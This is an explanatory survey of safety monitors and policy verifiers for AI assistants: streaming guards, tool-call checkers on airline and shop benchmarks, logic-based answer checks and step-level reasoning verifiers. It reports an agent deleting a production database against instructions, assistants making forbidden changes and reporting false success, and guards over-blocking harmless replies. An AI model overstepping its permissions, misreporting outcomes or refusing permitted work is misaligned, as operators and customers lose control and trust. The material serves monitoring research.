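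Developers of streaming guards train them on labeled, unfinished text, but disagree about what the label should mean. Suppose a rule forbids promising a refund that no manager has approved, and a reply breaks it by saying "Thanks for your patience. Your refund will arrive on Friday." One kind of label forecasts how likely the finished reply is to break the rule, based on how a language model continues the partial text. If the model wrote 16 continuations from each point, and 4 broke the rule after "Thanks for your patience" and 12 after "Your refund will", the forecast would rise from 25% to 75%.

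| Text so far | Label of the complete reply | Has the text broken the rule yet? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks for your patience. | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Thanks for your patience. Your refund will | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Thanks for your patience. Your refund will arrive on Friday. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic's 2025 classifier trains on the labels in the first of these columns, as FUDGE does. A polite greeting is therefore labelled as a violation when it opens a harmful reply, and 0 when it opens one of the many harmless replies. A classifier trained on both learns roughly what share of the replies with that greeting turned out to be harmful. This makes it a forecaster too, but its forecast depends on the mix of training examples. If half the replies that start with the greeting are harmful in training, the score after the greeting tends towards 0.5, even if such replies are almost always harmless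 in practice.

Cunningham and colleagues changed their probe's training loss to give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe therefore receives little penalty for low scores at the start of a harmful exchange, as long as the scores rise once the harm appears, but a large one for even a single high score in a harmless exchange. Such a false flag would also be a serious error in use. During training, the scores are also averaged over 16 tokens, so one alarming word isn't enough to trigger a flag.

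Qwen3Guard Stream learns the labels in the middle column. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the Qwen team found the token at which a reply turns unsafe:

1. Several language models continue the reply from each token, and a guard for complete replies judges the results. The token is a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial.
2. A large language model judges the text up to that token without guessing what comes next.
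3. The boundary is the first token at which both tests indicate a violation. Every earlier token gets the label "safe", and the boundary and every later token get the label of the complete reply.

The second test exists because a model may continue harmless text in a harmful way. Training minimises the average cross-entropy over all tokens, for both the severity and the category of harm. The guard can also return "controversial", which an operator may treat as either safe or unsafe.

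Yu and colleagues built SentGuard, which runs the same check at the end of each sentence. Its training set contains 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with the partial ones concentrated around the sentence where a reply goes wrong. They trained the guard first on complete conversations, then on a mixture of both, with four times the weight on the loss from partial ones. On WildGuardTest, a public safety benchmark, the final guard flagged 89% of unsafe replies within two sentences, compared with 61% for a guard trained only on complete conversations.

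Marking only selected parts of a reply also reduces the labelling work. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle both images and text, computes its loss only at the labelled positions.

*Predict, Don't React* trains its guard, StreamGuard, on the forecasts in the last column. Four language models each continue a partial reply four times, a guard for complete replies scores the 16 results, and the average score becomes the target. At the end of the reply, the target is the actual label instead. Training minimises binary cross-entropy against these targets. Because each forecast is tied to a piece of text rather than a token position, developers can reuse the data for models that divide text into tokens differently. Generating all the continuations takes a lot of computation, but labelling only some positions in long replies worked about as well.

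### On time, late or never

*Predict, Don't React* compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard Stream on 813 unsafe replies in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. A flag is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The false-alarm figures come from a separate set of harmless replies worded like unsafe ones. All the guards have 8 billion parameters. The last two rows show versions of StreamGuard trained on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of their average.

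| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Forecasting improved results modestly, mostly by reducing misses. Choosing between the average and the highest score matters about as much as choosing between forecasting and boundary detection.

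"On time" is also a generous measure, because it includes flags at the end of the unsafe sentence, when an application that shows each token immediately would already have displayed most of it. In 91% of the examples, the first unsafe sentence is the first sentence of the reply, so the test provides little evidence about replies that go wrong later. Unsafe content is harder to catch when the text includes a reasoning trace. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that the guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence for 86% of ordinary replies, but with a reasoning trace included, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

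SentGuard checks and releases text one sentence at a time, so the user doesn't see half a sentence. While the guard checks one sentence, the model writes the next. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, an average sentence had 10 tokens and a check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes such a sentence in 200 milliseconds, so the first one would appear after 236 milliseconds, sooner than with a fixed buffer of 25 tokens. Later checks finish before the model has written the next sentence. If the model instead paused for every check, a reply of 16 sentences would take 576 milliseconds longer. The user waits longer for long sentences because the guard can't release any part of a sentence until it ends.

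Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.4% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard Stream averaged about 70% and 9.3% on the same tests. Sentences are counted from the start of the reply, so flagging a reply after its second sentence counts as a success even if the first was unsafe and the user has already seen it. SentGuard also reduced computation by stopping unsafe replies early, which saved between 64 and 451 tokens per reply, depending on the benchmark.

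In *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a small version of Qwen3Guard Stream reads every token. When it flags one, a second verifier built on the same model writes a short prediction of how the reply will continue, reasons about the reply so far and the prediction together, and gives its own verdict. FreoStream stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

The researchers tested FreoStream on GPT-4o's replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The small guard alone blocked 28.4% of the replies, and FreoStream blocked 7.2%. On DeepSeek-R1's replies, the rate fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. These rates can't be compared with the false-alarm rates above, because the researchers chose requests that guards tend to misjudge.

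Because the second verifier can only clear replies, it can let more harmful ones through, but with GPT-4o the share let through rose only from 12.0% without the reasoning step to 12.5% with it. Timing may be a larger problem. The model keeps writing while the second verifier reasons for up to 1,024 tokens, and each second of reasoning adds 50 tokens to the reply at the speed assumed here. Wang and colleagues measured the total time, but that isn't enough to tell how much harmful text reaches the user before both verdicts are in. An operator would need a buffer much longer than 25 tokens to hide that text.

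### Text that looks bad midway

Suppose a customer asks the shop about a rumour, and the assistant begins, "Some websites say we pay out gift cards in cash." Its next sentence would be "That is wrong." A guard that stops the reply after the first sentence blocks a good answer. If the application is streaming the reply, the customer also sees the false claim without the correction.

Whether an early stop is fair therefore depends on the requirement. No later sentence can undo the release of a card number, and a warning at the end doesn't make weapon instructions harmless, so a gate can fairly stop those replies at once. But a rule against misleading customers applies to the reply as a whole. After the first sentence about gift cards, the strict verdict is still undecided, and a guard that returns "unsafe" is only predicting what the rest of the reply will say.

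Forecasting improves a guard's guess about how a reply will end, but the guess remains uncertain. If the guard stops every reply that it correctly estimates to have an 80% risk, one in five of those it blocks would have ended well. Averaging scores over 16 tokens keeps a single alarming word from stopping a reply, but a quoted paragraph of alarming text is much longer and can still trigger a stop.

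Wang and colleagues describe errors of this kind. A guard may stop at the word "overdose" in a reply about preventing overdoses. Many such flags seem avoidable, since FreoStream's second verifier removed about three-quarters of them on GPT-4o's replies. That verifier can still predict the wrong ending, and the tests did not separate quotations that are later rebutted from other harmless text.

Some guards base their decisions on the request instead of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a guard on pairs of replies to the same request, one unsafe and one safe. In only 13.9% of the pairs did the guard flag the unsafe reply and not the safe one. On the unsafe replies, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the unsafe content began. In an intermediate version of the model, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the reply, when the guard had little to go on except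 the request. HaloGuard's developers added further training to make the guard base its decisions on the reply.

This finding also raises doubts about how to interpret early detection. *Predict, Don't React* counts a flag raised before the violation as on time, and Yu and colleagues count it as early detection. A guard could raise some of these flags because the request looks suspicious, and this would show only in its false alarms on safe replies to the same requests.

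Wrong stops also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false alarms on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. A chemistry student may therefore be refused much more often than the average of one in 2,000 requests.

For requirements that depend on the whole reply, a gate could pause the display instead of ending the reply. The model would keep writing out of the user's view, and the gate would release the text if the next few sentences showed that it met the requirement. At 50 tokens a second, another 80 tokens would take 1.6 seconds, and only users with flagged replies would wait. SentGuard's "uncertain" verdict allows this policy, because an operator can respond to it by continuing to monitor the reply. If the rebuttal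 comes only at the end of a long answer, the pause lasts as long as a check on the complete draft.

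## Turning written policies into checks on actions (2024–2026)

A check on a tool call has to come before the function runs, because a later check can't undo a cancelled flight or a refund. Companies often rely on the model instead, putting the policy in its prompt and telling it to comply. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because nothing stops a model that doesn't comply. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

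The function the model calls may not block a forbidden action either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a cancellation function that checks only whether a reservation exists. If the fare rules forbid the cancellation, the function cancels anyway and reports success, and the assistant may tell the customer that the cancellation succeeded. In the paper's tests of an airline assistant running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. A retry loop can't repair these failures because there is no error to trigger a retry.

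### Benchmarks with a policy to follow

These airline tasks come from tau²-bench, which Barres and colleagues released in 2025 as the successor to tau-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024). In both benchmarks, a language model plays a customer. The assistant has a policy document in its prompt and separate functions for looking up and changing records. Kang, Yu and Hwang explain in *POLICYGUIDE* (2026) that a task counts as solved only if the database ends in the correct state and the conversation meets any stated conditions. An assistant that makes a forbidden change therefore fails the task.

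The benchmarks cover an airline (50 tasks) and a shop (114 tasks). tau²-bench also has a telecom company (114 tasks), where only the customer can carry out some of the steps. The airline's policy lets customers add checked bags but not remove them, and forbids changes to the number of passengers. It allows cancellations only on certain grounds, such as the booking having been made within the last 24 hours. Before any change, the assistant must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. The right response is to refuse what the customer wants in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 7 of the 114 shop tasks.

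Researchers run each task several times and report pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If the assistant succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of c. The final score is the average over all tasks. An assistant that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 80% on the task for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 and zero for k = 5. GPT-4o mini scored 29.6% on the airline tasks for k = 1 and 8.0% for k = 5. A real customer's request gets only one attempt, so an assistant with a low pass^5 may well fail a customer whose request it handled correctly in testing.

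### Checks written by hand

Reddy and colleagues wrote four code verifiers from the airline's policy. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The model receives the reason instead of the function's result and can try something else. The verifiers never change a record or use a model. To audit them, the researchers counted a block as correct if the benchmark's solution avoids the blocked call.

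| Verifier | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flight rules forbid | 161 | 100% |
| Read first | Changes to a record the assistant has not looked up | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Removing bags, or charging the wrong price for them | 42 | 5% |
| Passengers | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

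With all four verifiers in place, the share of tasks solved rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. For k = 5, the share rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a verifier blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one of them, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation. The cancellation verifier reads the booking record, so the lie doesn't affect its result. The assistant solved this task in all 16 attempts with the verifiers and in at most one of 16 without them.

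The cancellation verifier was the most useful. When Reddy and colleagues removed verifiers one at a time from a slightly larger set, success fell only when they removed that one. The baggage verifier blocked 40 legitimate calls and 2 forbidden ones, because a code verifier applies its rule consistently even when the rule is mistaken. Blocking a call correctly also doesn't complete the task. In one case the assistant kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. If a verifier crashes, the software lets the call through, so the guarantee holds only while the verifiers work.

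The benefit also depends on how permissive the functions are. The shop's functions in tau²-bench already reject many forbidden calls with an error. On eight of its tasks, hand-written verifiers lowered the number of successful attempts from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug blocked corrected calls that the functions would have accepted. On the airline tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with verifiers, so newer models still attempt forbidden changes. That result comes from a single set of runs, and Reddy and colleagues had no separate tasks on which to test the verifiers after writing them.

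### Verifiers that read the conversation

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements they counted in the airline's policy depend on the conversation or on what the assistant has already looked up. For example, a booking record can't show whether the customer said yes.

They also calculated what a verifier loses if it sees only the proposed call. Let p be the probability that the call complies, given the call and everything before it. If the verifier's output is an estimate of that probability, the lowest average squared error it can achieve from the call alone is

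E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | call)].

The first term is the error that would remain even if the verifier read the whole conversation. The second is the error added by not reading it. Suppose the assistant makes identical booking calls, half after the customer has agreed and half without asking. Then p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.25, the error of a verifier that outputs 50% every time.

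PolicyGuard is an LLM verifier that checks an assistant's function calls against a written policy. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a checklist for each function that changes records. When the assistant proposes such a call, the verifier receives the call, the checklist, the full policy and the conversation. It marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short message about what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance. It does not check calls that only look up information.

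Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a set of Python checks that Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) generate from the policy. These checks do not read the conversation. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks that each assistant solved in all four attempts. PolicyGuard used the same model as the assistant.

| Assistant's model | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
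| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

PolicyGuard helped all three models, although with 50 tasks the gains are statistically clear only when the models' results are combined. The gains came mostly from refusals. With PolicyGuard, every model correctly refused all 24 tasks that called for refusal, in all four attempts at each. On the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 and Gemini did no better than without it. ToolGuard hurt two of the models because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

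Much of PolicyGuard's usefulness comes from the verifier's access to the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the verifier without checklists, the assistant failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. When that verifier could read the conversation, the assistant succeeded in 26% of attempts. A separate verifier also worked better than self-review. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it solved 50% of the airline tasks in all four attempts, compared with 58% with PolicyGuard.

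In the telecom tasks, PolicyGuard raised the pass^4 score only from 19.3% to 20.2%. These tasks require the assistant to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and confirm that it worked, and much of this can go wrong before the assistant makes any call that PolicyGuard would check. The same researchers built PolicyGuide for such cases. It compiles the policy into a graph of steps, each with a completion condition. Before the assistant answers each customer message, an LLM verifier finds where each open request is in the graph, moves past the completed steps and tells the assistant what to do next.

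PolicyGuide raised pass^4 from 19.3% to 61.4% in telecom, from 46% to 62% for the airline and from 59.6% to 61.4% for the shop. On 40 telecom tasks, the score was 67.5% with the graph and 35% when the verifier had only the policy text. Kang and colleagues describe the system as advisory. It can intercept a call that the graph doesn't yet allow, but it mainly steers the assistant and doesn't guarantee that every forbidden call is blocked.

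### Compiling a policy into code or logic

An LLM verifier reinterprets the policy for every call. Several systems instead use a language model to translate the policy once, then apply the translation with ordinary software.

ToolGuard tests its translation of written policies into Python checks. A language model writes examples of compliant and violating calls, and the system rewrites each check until it handles them correctly. This catches programming errors, but a misreading of the policy can affect both the examples and the code.

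VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, developed at Google, adds a mathematical proof. A language model lists the ambiguities in a request, and the user resolves them. The model then writes a policy function and formal conditions for it. After testing the function, a program verifier tries to prove

{P} f {Q},

which means that if the conditions P hold before the function f runs, the conditions Q hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model uses the counterexample to revise the function.

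The proof shows that the code matches the formal conditions, but not that the conditions match what the user meant. A language model wrote the conditions too, and Miculicich and colleagues say that a person must check them. At run time, another model call reads the assistant's data and fills in the function's arguments, so a proven function can still receive the wrong input. VeriGuard made no errors in a test of access to hospital databases. In a test of rules for web tasks, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, and most of its errors were false alarms.

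FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translates policies into Datalog, a logical language originally developed for querying databases. In Datalog, the shop's payment rule might be

Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not OriginalMethod(a).

A FORGE rule can, for example, block a refund that does not go to the original payment method. FORGE also records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, so that a rule can depend on the history. Evaluating the rules always ends with a single verdict. An action that the rules deny never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee that policies are translated correctly from ordinary language into rules, and the translation may omit a condition or invent one.

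Across three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. The median verdict took less than a millisecond. Rules about the conversation are harder to write this way. One airline rule blocks a booking that includes bags if the customer never asked for any. According to Kang and colleagues, FORGE's published airline policy tests such conditions by searching the messages for listed keywords, which can fail when a customer uses other words.

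Winston and colleagues (2026) translate policies into logical constraints with human guidance. On every call, their system runs a solver, a program that tests whether constraints can all be true at once. Bhat and colleagues' *interwhen* system also generates verifiers and uses proofs written in Lean, a proof-checking language.

### Rules that cannot work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong when software enforces a language model's rules exactly as written. Their compiler, NOMOS, has four passes:

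1. Parse splits the policy into clauses.
2. Extract asks a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules that block certain tools under a certain condition. The model must choose the condition from a fixed list that people have prepared. This pass runs five times, because the answers vary.
3. Resolve compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments. It repairs or rejects candidates that could not work, merges duplicates and drops rules that only a minority of the five runs produced.
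4. Materialize writes out the remaining rules, each with its policy sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. At run time, a code verifier applies the rules to each proposed call. It takes facts from tool results and the customer's messages and ignores the assistant's claims.

The shop's policy in tau²-bench requires the assistant to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up the account by email address, or by name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. This included the two lookup tools used for authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Resolve detected the conflict using its table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and removed the two lookup tools from the rule. The repaired rule still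 blocks ten other tools until the customer is authenticated.

Other candidates had different defects. Some required the customer's approval for a simple lookup, such as checking a flight's status. Others depended on an argument the tool doesn't have, or required authentication at the airline, which has no authentication tool. The table shows what happened to all the candidates.

| | Airline | Shop |
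|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as unworkable | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few runs produced them | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

The airline's 79 candidates were reduced to 10 rules and the shop's 53 to 5, but these drops exaggerate the language model's errors because most of the removed candidates were duplicates from repeated runs. Resolve also repaired five candidates in each domain. Counting both repairs and rejections, 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the shop's had a defect that would have kept them from working properly.

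When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on another set of candidates, NOMOS produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 shop rules, 3 of which could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools.

These checks can't detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. The telecom policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS compiled this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time anyone should send one. To find such errors, NOMOS replays each rule on recorded conversations that ended successfully without it. The mistaken rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. NOMOS flags a rule for repair if it would block at least 90% of a tool's calls, so a mistaken rule that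 blocks a smaller share can get through.

### Fewer violations and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues tested the rules with Gemma 4 26B, an open model that a company can run on its own machines. They counted violations using separate hand-written sets of 16 airline rules and 11 shop rules, to avoid evaluating NOMOS against its own rules.

| | Airline, no verifier | Airline, NOMOS | Shop, no verifier | Shop, NOMOS |
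|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-changing calls that went through | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Calls that NOMOS refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Tasks solved (pass^1) | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks solved without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The violation rate fell sharply in both domains, but the airline assistant also made only a third as many changes. An assistant that did nothing would have no violations, so a lower rate alone doesn't show that the assistant still did useful work.

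How many compliant changes were lost with NOMOS depends on what counts as confirmation. NOMOS and the hand-written rules require a new "yes" for every change. By that standard, compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, which suggests that nearly all the lost calls were violations. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the assistant has announced together, the violation rate without NOMOS was only 36.8%, and compliant changes fell by about half, from 223 to 113.

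Much of the gain in airline task success may come from assistants that now correctly make no changes. Refusing is the right response in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so an assistant that never changed a record could solve up to 48% of them. Gemma with NOMOS solved 47.6%. Llama 3.3 70B, another open model, improved from 22.8% to 46.8% under the same rules, while the number of record changes it made fell from 413 to 28 over 250 conversations.

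The shop is a better test of useful work, because 107 of its 114 tasks require a change. There the assistant made almost as many changes as before, and the number of compliant ones rose from 423 to 542. Most of NOMOS's refusals were for missing confirmation, so the assistant probably asked the customer and tried again. The small drop in tasks solved was not statistically significant. NOMOS thus prevented most violations in the shop with little loss of useful work, although on the looser reading of confirmation the violation rate fell by less, from 13.6% to 5.3%.

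NOMOS still blocked some allowed actions and missed some violations. One airline rule blocks all changes to basic economy flights, although the policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go, much like the payment rule in the gift-card example. A missing rule causes no error message, so an operator would need a separate check, like the hand-written one, to notice that it is missing.

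### Code verifiers and LLM verifiers compared

The table compares results on the airline tasks for k = 1. The starting points differ because the assistants ran on different models.

| System | Who writes the rules | Model calls by the verifier | Assistant's model | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | People | None | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| ToolGuard | A language model, with tests | None | GPT 5.4 | 64.0% → 57.5% |
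| FORGE | A language model, with review | None | Three models | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| NOMOS | A language model, with automatic checks | None | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| PolicyGuard | A language model | One per proposed change | GPT 5.4 | 64.0% → 71.0% |
| PolicyGuide | A language model, with review | At least one per customer message | GPT 5.4 | 64.0% → 77.5% |

Yu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by building their own version of PolicyGuard, an LLM verifier, and running it on the same airline tasks as NOMOS. The two solved almost the same share of tasks for k = 1 (47.2% for the LLM verifier and 47.6% for NOMOS), and the difference for k = 5 (38% and 32%) was not significant either. But the LLM verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and made the average conversation 74% longer, while NOMOS took about three microseconds per verdict. With a locally run model as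 the verifier, the k = 5 score fell to 16%. A company that can't send customer conversations to an outside provider may therefore do better with compiled rules.

The two kinds of verifier also make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 calls that their hand-coded rules had already classified, and its verdicts differed on 77. The records showed that Claude was wrong in 30 cases, including four in which it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour deadline. The rules had missed a violation in three cases. Another 43 disagreements depended on how to read the policy, most often on whether one "yes" covers several changes, and one remained unresolved. When the policy leaves a question open, its owner has to decide the answer and write it down, because no verifier can settle it.

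A code verifier suits requirements about dates, prices and payment methods, which software can read from the records and compare exactly. It guarantees only that calls matching its rules won't run. An LLM verifier suits requirements about what the customer asked for or agreed to. It may also catch a violation of a clause that a compiler missed, because it reads the whole policy, but nobody can guarantee its verdicts. The two can be combined so that code makes the exact comparisons, the model judges the conversation, and a call runs only if both allow it.

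### Checking an answer with logic

NOMOS and PolicyGuard check tool calls, so neither would stop an assistant that promises a forbidden refund without issuing one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that tests the answer itself against logical rules. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the service translates the conversation into an "if–then" statement, in which the premises are the facts of the customer's situation and the claims are what the answer asserts. It then tests whether the claims follow from the premises and the policy's rules.

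Suppose a customer writes, "I paid with a gift card. Can I have the refund on my credit card?" and the assistant answers, "Yes, we'll refund your credit card." The premise is that the customer paid with a gift card, and the claim is that the refund can go to a credit card. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method, so the result is "invalid", and the service returns the rule that the answer contradicts. If the customer hadn't mentioned how they paid, the result would be "satisfiable", meaning the answer is right in some cases and wrong in others. The service would describe one case of each, and the assistant could ask how the customer paid.

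There are seven possible results:

| Result | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claims follow from the premises and rules | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The claims contradict a rule | Rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claims hold only under some conditions | Add the conditions, or ask the customer |
| Impossible | The premises or the rules contradict each other | Ask the customer, then review the policy |
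| Ambiguous translation | The text has several possible readings | Ask the customer |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the service's limits | Split it up, or send a fallback |
| No translation | Nothing in the text matches the policy's terms | Send the answer unchecked, or use another check |

The service only reports these results, so the company's own software has to block or rewrite the answer. AWS suggests a retry loop that shows the model the rule its answer broke and stops after two to five rounds. Developers also have to mark the text they want checked. With two of the three ways of calling the service, unmarked text goes through unchecked with no error message, and the only sign is a usage count of zero.

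In this design, a logical proof is reliable only if two translations are correct. The first turns the policy into rules, as in FORGE and NOMOS. The second turns each conversation into premises and claims, and can introduce an error each time. Several models translate the text, and the service reports an ambiguous translation if they disagree. This exposes some errors but misses any that all the models make.

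The translation can also be incomplete. If the assistant adds "and you'll get a voucher for the delay", but the policy has no term for vouchers, the service lists that claim as untranslated and may still mark the rest of the answer valid. The premises can be false too, because they may come from the customer. If a customer misremembers paying by credit card, the answer could follow from the rules and still be wrong. The verifier for the shop's payment rule avoids this by reading the order record.

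AWS describes a valid answer as "mathematically proven correct" given the premises and rules, but its guide gives no figures for how often the translation is right. Research on other systems gives some idea of how well language models turn policies into rules. Yu and colleagues cite tests with embodied agents in which a language model wrote the rules in AgentSpec, a rule language for agents. Of the violations these rules flagged, 96% were real (precision), and the rules caught 71% of all violations (recall). In conversations without a verifier, NOMOS's rules would have refused 97% of the airline violations and 81% of the shop violations that the hand-written rules found. Neither result measures the second translation.

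## Checking reasoning steps before the answer (2026)

A forbidden refund often results from an earlier mistake. For instance, the assistant may misread the order record and reason correctly from there. A check on the tool call can stop the refund, but by then the model may have written thousands of tokens it has to discard. A check on the final answer can miss the mistake if the answer is only a number or a letter. A verifier that tests the reasoning trace while the model is writing it could avoid both problems, if the trace shows enough of the model's reasoning.

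### Graded steps and memorised rules

Early work on checking steps dealt with mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people read solutions written by a model and label each line as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a version of GPT-4 that grades steps, known as a process reward model. If it gives step t a probability pₜ of being correct, the score of a solution with T steps is

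p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T.

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a solution a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.2, the solution's score falls to 0.17, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, which was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. They also tested 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions to each. On these questions, the step grader picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for a majority vote.

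A grader trained on final answers can learn to approve solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) calls such solutions "spurious guessing" and counts them separately from correct reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues' grader scored every step, but only after the solution was complete, so a low score on one step could not stop the model from writing the next. The grader was also trained on labels for mathematical correctness, so it could not apply other requirements, such as a shop's refund policy.

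*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for these graders. A common substitute for human labels is to let a model continue from each step several times and label the step with the share of continuations that reach the known answer. Streaming guards get their forecasts the same way. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step graders typically failed on problems harder than those in the standard test sets and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. Researchers still use step graders. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), for example, multiplies step probabilities to guide a search through possible solutions, but treats the verifier as fallible.

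OpenAI tried something different in December 2024, which was to teach a model the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company trained its o-series reasoning models:

1. Developers put the relevant safety rules in a model's prompt and collect answers whose reasoning refers to those rules.
2. They remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on what is left, so it learns to recall the rules unaided.
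3. They train it further with a reward model that can read the rules and scores the results.

The o1 model trained this way did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But the reward model is used only during training. After that, the method has no separate verifier to compare the reasoning with the rules, correct a misstated rule, or hold back the answer.

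### How interwhen interrupts a model

Bhat and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and three universities, built *interwhen* to check a trace while the model is still writing it. Each requirement becomes a function that takes the trace so far and returns satisfied, violated or undecided. A trace complies as long as no function returns violated, so an undecided result never interrupts the model.

The hard part is finding something to test. A reasoning trace contains guesses, dead ends and corrections, and a program can't easily tell which claims the model still holds. Asking the model to reason in a fixed format would solve this but might make it reason worse. *interwhen* leaves the original prompt alone and questions a copy of the model instead:

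1. At intervals, the software forks the trace, which means that it starts a second run of the model from the same text. In the puzzle experiments it did this after every 40 blank lines.
2. It adds a short instruction to the copy. In the Game of 24, the copy has to complete the sentence "The expression that I found till now is". This takes about 20 tokens.
3. Verifiers test what the copy wrote. The original run continues in the meantime.
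4. If a verifier finds a violation, the software stops the original run, deletes everything after the fork, inserts an explanation of the error and lets the model continue from there.
5. Once the number of corrections exceeds a limit set in advance, the system abstains and returns no answer.

If no verifier objects, the model's text is the same as it would have been without any checks.

When an assistant uses tools, each call is a natural point to check, and the software can read the function's name and arguments directly. A small model with 3 billion parameters extracts any other facts from the customer's message. In the gift-card example, the verifier compares the order's payment source with the refund's destination and rejects the call if they differ. In a similar case in Lara and Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen*, the model receives the feedback "Refund to credit card not allowed" and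 corrects the call. Lookups change nothing, so they can go ahead while the verifiers are still working, but a refund has to wait for the result.

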